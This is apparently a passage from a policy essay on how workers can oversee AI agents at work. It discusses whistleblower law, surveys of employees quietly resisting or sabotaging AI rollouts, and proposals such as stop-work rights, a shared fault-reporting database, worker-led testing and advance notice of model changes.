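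The federal bill might help some of these people. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) says it protects "those developing and deploying AI", which could include staff at a company that only uses an agent. But it may not help a clerk who warns another company's accounts department, because the clerk is not reporting to the government. *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (Politics and Rights Review, 2026) criticises American law for punishing workers who report to the wrong audience, and argues that protection should depend on the warning, whoever receives it.

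### Quiet non-use and sabotage

Many workers object to AI without telling anyone. Fortune (2026) reports that 29% of employees and 44% of Generation Z employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy in a survey for the AI company Writer. The word "sabotage" covers very different behaviour here, and it hardly fits someone who simply avoids a bad tool. Smith (2026), in *Are your workers actively sabotaging your AI rollout?*, lists refusing to use tools, ignoring guidelines, deliberately producing poor output and entering company secrets into unapproved programs.

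WRITER surveyed only employees who already used generative AI at work, 1,200 in total, so the survey left out people who had avoided AI completely. The company also sells AI agents to businesses and benefits if managers think they need help with adoption. The percentages are a poor guide to how many workers resist, but they suggest that quiet resistance is common.

A clerk who distrusts an agent and quietly pays her invoices by hand may protect her own suppliers, but nobody learns that the agent accepts new bank details without a check. Her manager sees only a low usage figure and sends her on a training course, and the clerk at the next desk goes on using the agent.

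Deliberately poor output does more damage because it mixes failures staged by employees with real ones. An investigator who later reads the logs can't tell whether the agent misread an invoice or an employee gave it a bad one on purpose. Once managers know that some staff do this, they have an excuse to dismiss honest reports too.

Employers' reactions can make people even less likely to speak up. Aram Arslanian, a leadership consultant whom Smith interviewed, distinguishes "challengers", who ask detailed questions about a change, from "detractors", who cause chaos and probably shouldn't be in the organisation. The distinction is sensible, but a manager under pressure to show results may struggle to decide, for example, whether a clerk who asks every week why the agent skips the phone call is a challenger or a detractor.

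Fear for their jobs gives workers another reason not to cooperate. Jamie MacLennan of Telus Health, a company that sells health services to employers, said its research was finding a "significant number" of saboteurs, but gave no figure. He blamed employers who tell staff that AI will take their jobs (Human Resources Director's *Staff sabotaging AI rollouts over job security fears* (2026)). If he is right, employers might get more fault reports by promising that nobody will lose a job for helping to correct the agent than by adding another reporting form.

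### Changes that would strengthen the check

The easiest improvement is a limited stop-work right for people who supervise agents. An employer or a union contract could let a clerk hold any payment that meets agreed conditions, such as new bank details or a duplicate invoice number, and exclude the time this takes from her performance figures. Some suppliers would wait longer for their money, and some clerks would hold payments needlessly, but the company could limit the delays by requiring a supervisor to decide on each hold within a few hours. The AI Act's rules on human overseers are a step toward such a right, but they cover only high-risk systems and will not apply before December 2027.

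Works councils, unions and safety representatives could also send reports of faults and near misses to a shared database. Aviation has had a similar system since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. People trust the system partly because NASA is not the regulator.

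An equivalent database for AI agents would need staff to sort the reports. Sidhu and colleagues warn that wider reporting duties may burden the people who report and the authorities. Companies would also worry about exposing trade secrets or showing criminals how to deceive an agent. The database could begin with a short form covering the product, the version, what the agent did and whether anyone stopped it, and staff could warn the vendor before publishing a weakness. It would also need a rule that lets works council members submit the form despite their duty of confidentiality.

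The database would be more useful if employees' representatives tested agents themselves. Several councils or unions could share the cost of an expert, but if they all relied on the same one, they would all miss the problems that person missed, much as they do when they rely on vendor documents. They could share the testing method and have each workplace try it on its own invoices. This takes staff time, and the employer would have to provide a copy of the agent that can't make real payments.

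Vendors could announce each model replacement in advance and let customers keep the old version for, say, 30 days. Clerks could then compare the two before the new one paid anybody. The vendor would have to run two versions at once. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, because customers who delayed might miss them.

None of this helps a clerk whose workplace has no representatives. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* urges unions to organise in the sectors where workers are most exposed to AI and union membership is lowest. That would take years. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy, at Harvard Law School, suggests that American states and cities could empower workers' organisations to monitor and enforce AI laws. If such an organisation could accept complaints from non-members, a clerk at a firm with 30 employees could report the agent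 without first winning a union election. The investigators would need funding. Employers would also object to inspections by an organisation that recruits their staff, as businesses in New South Wales objected to union access to digital work systems.
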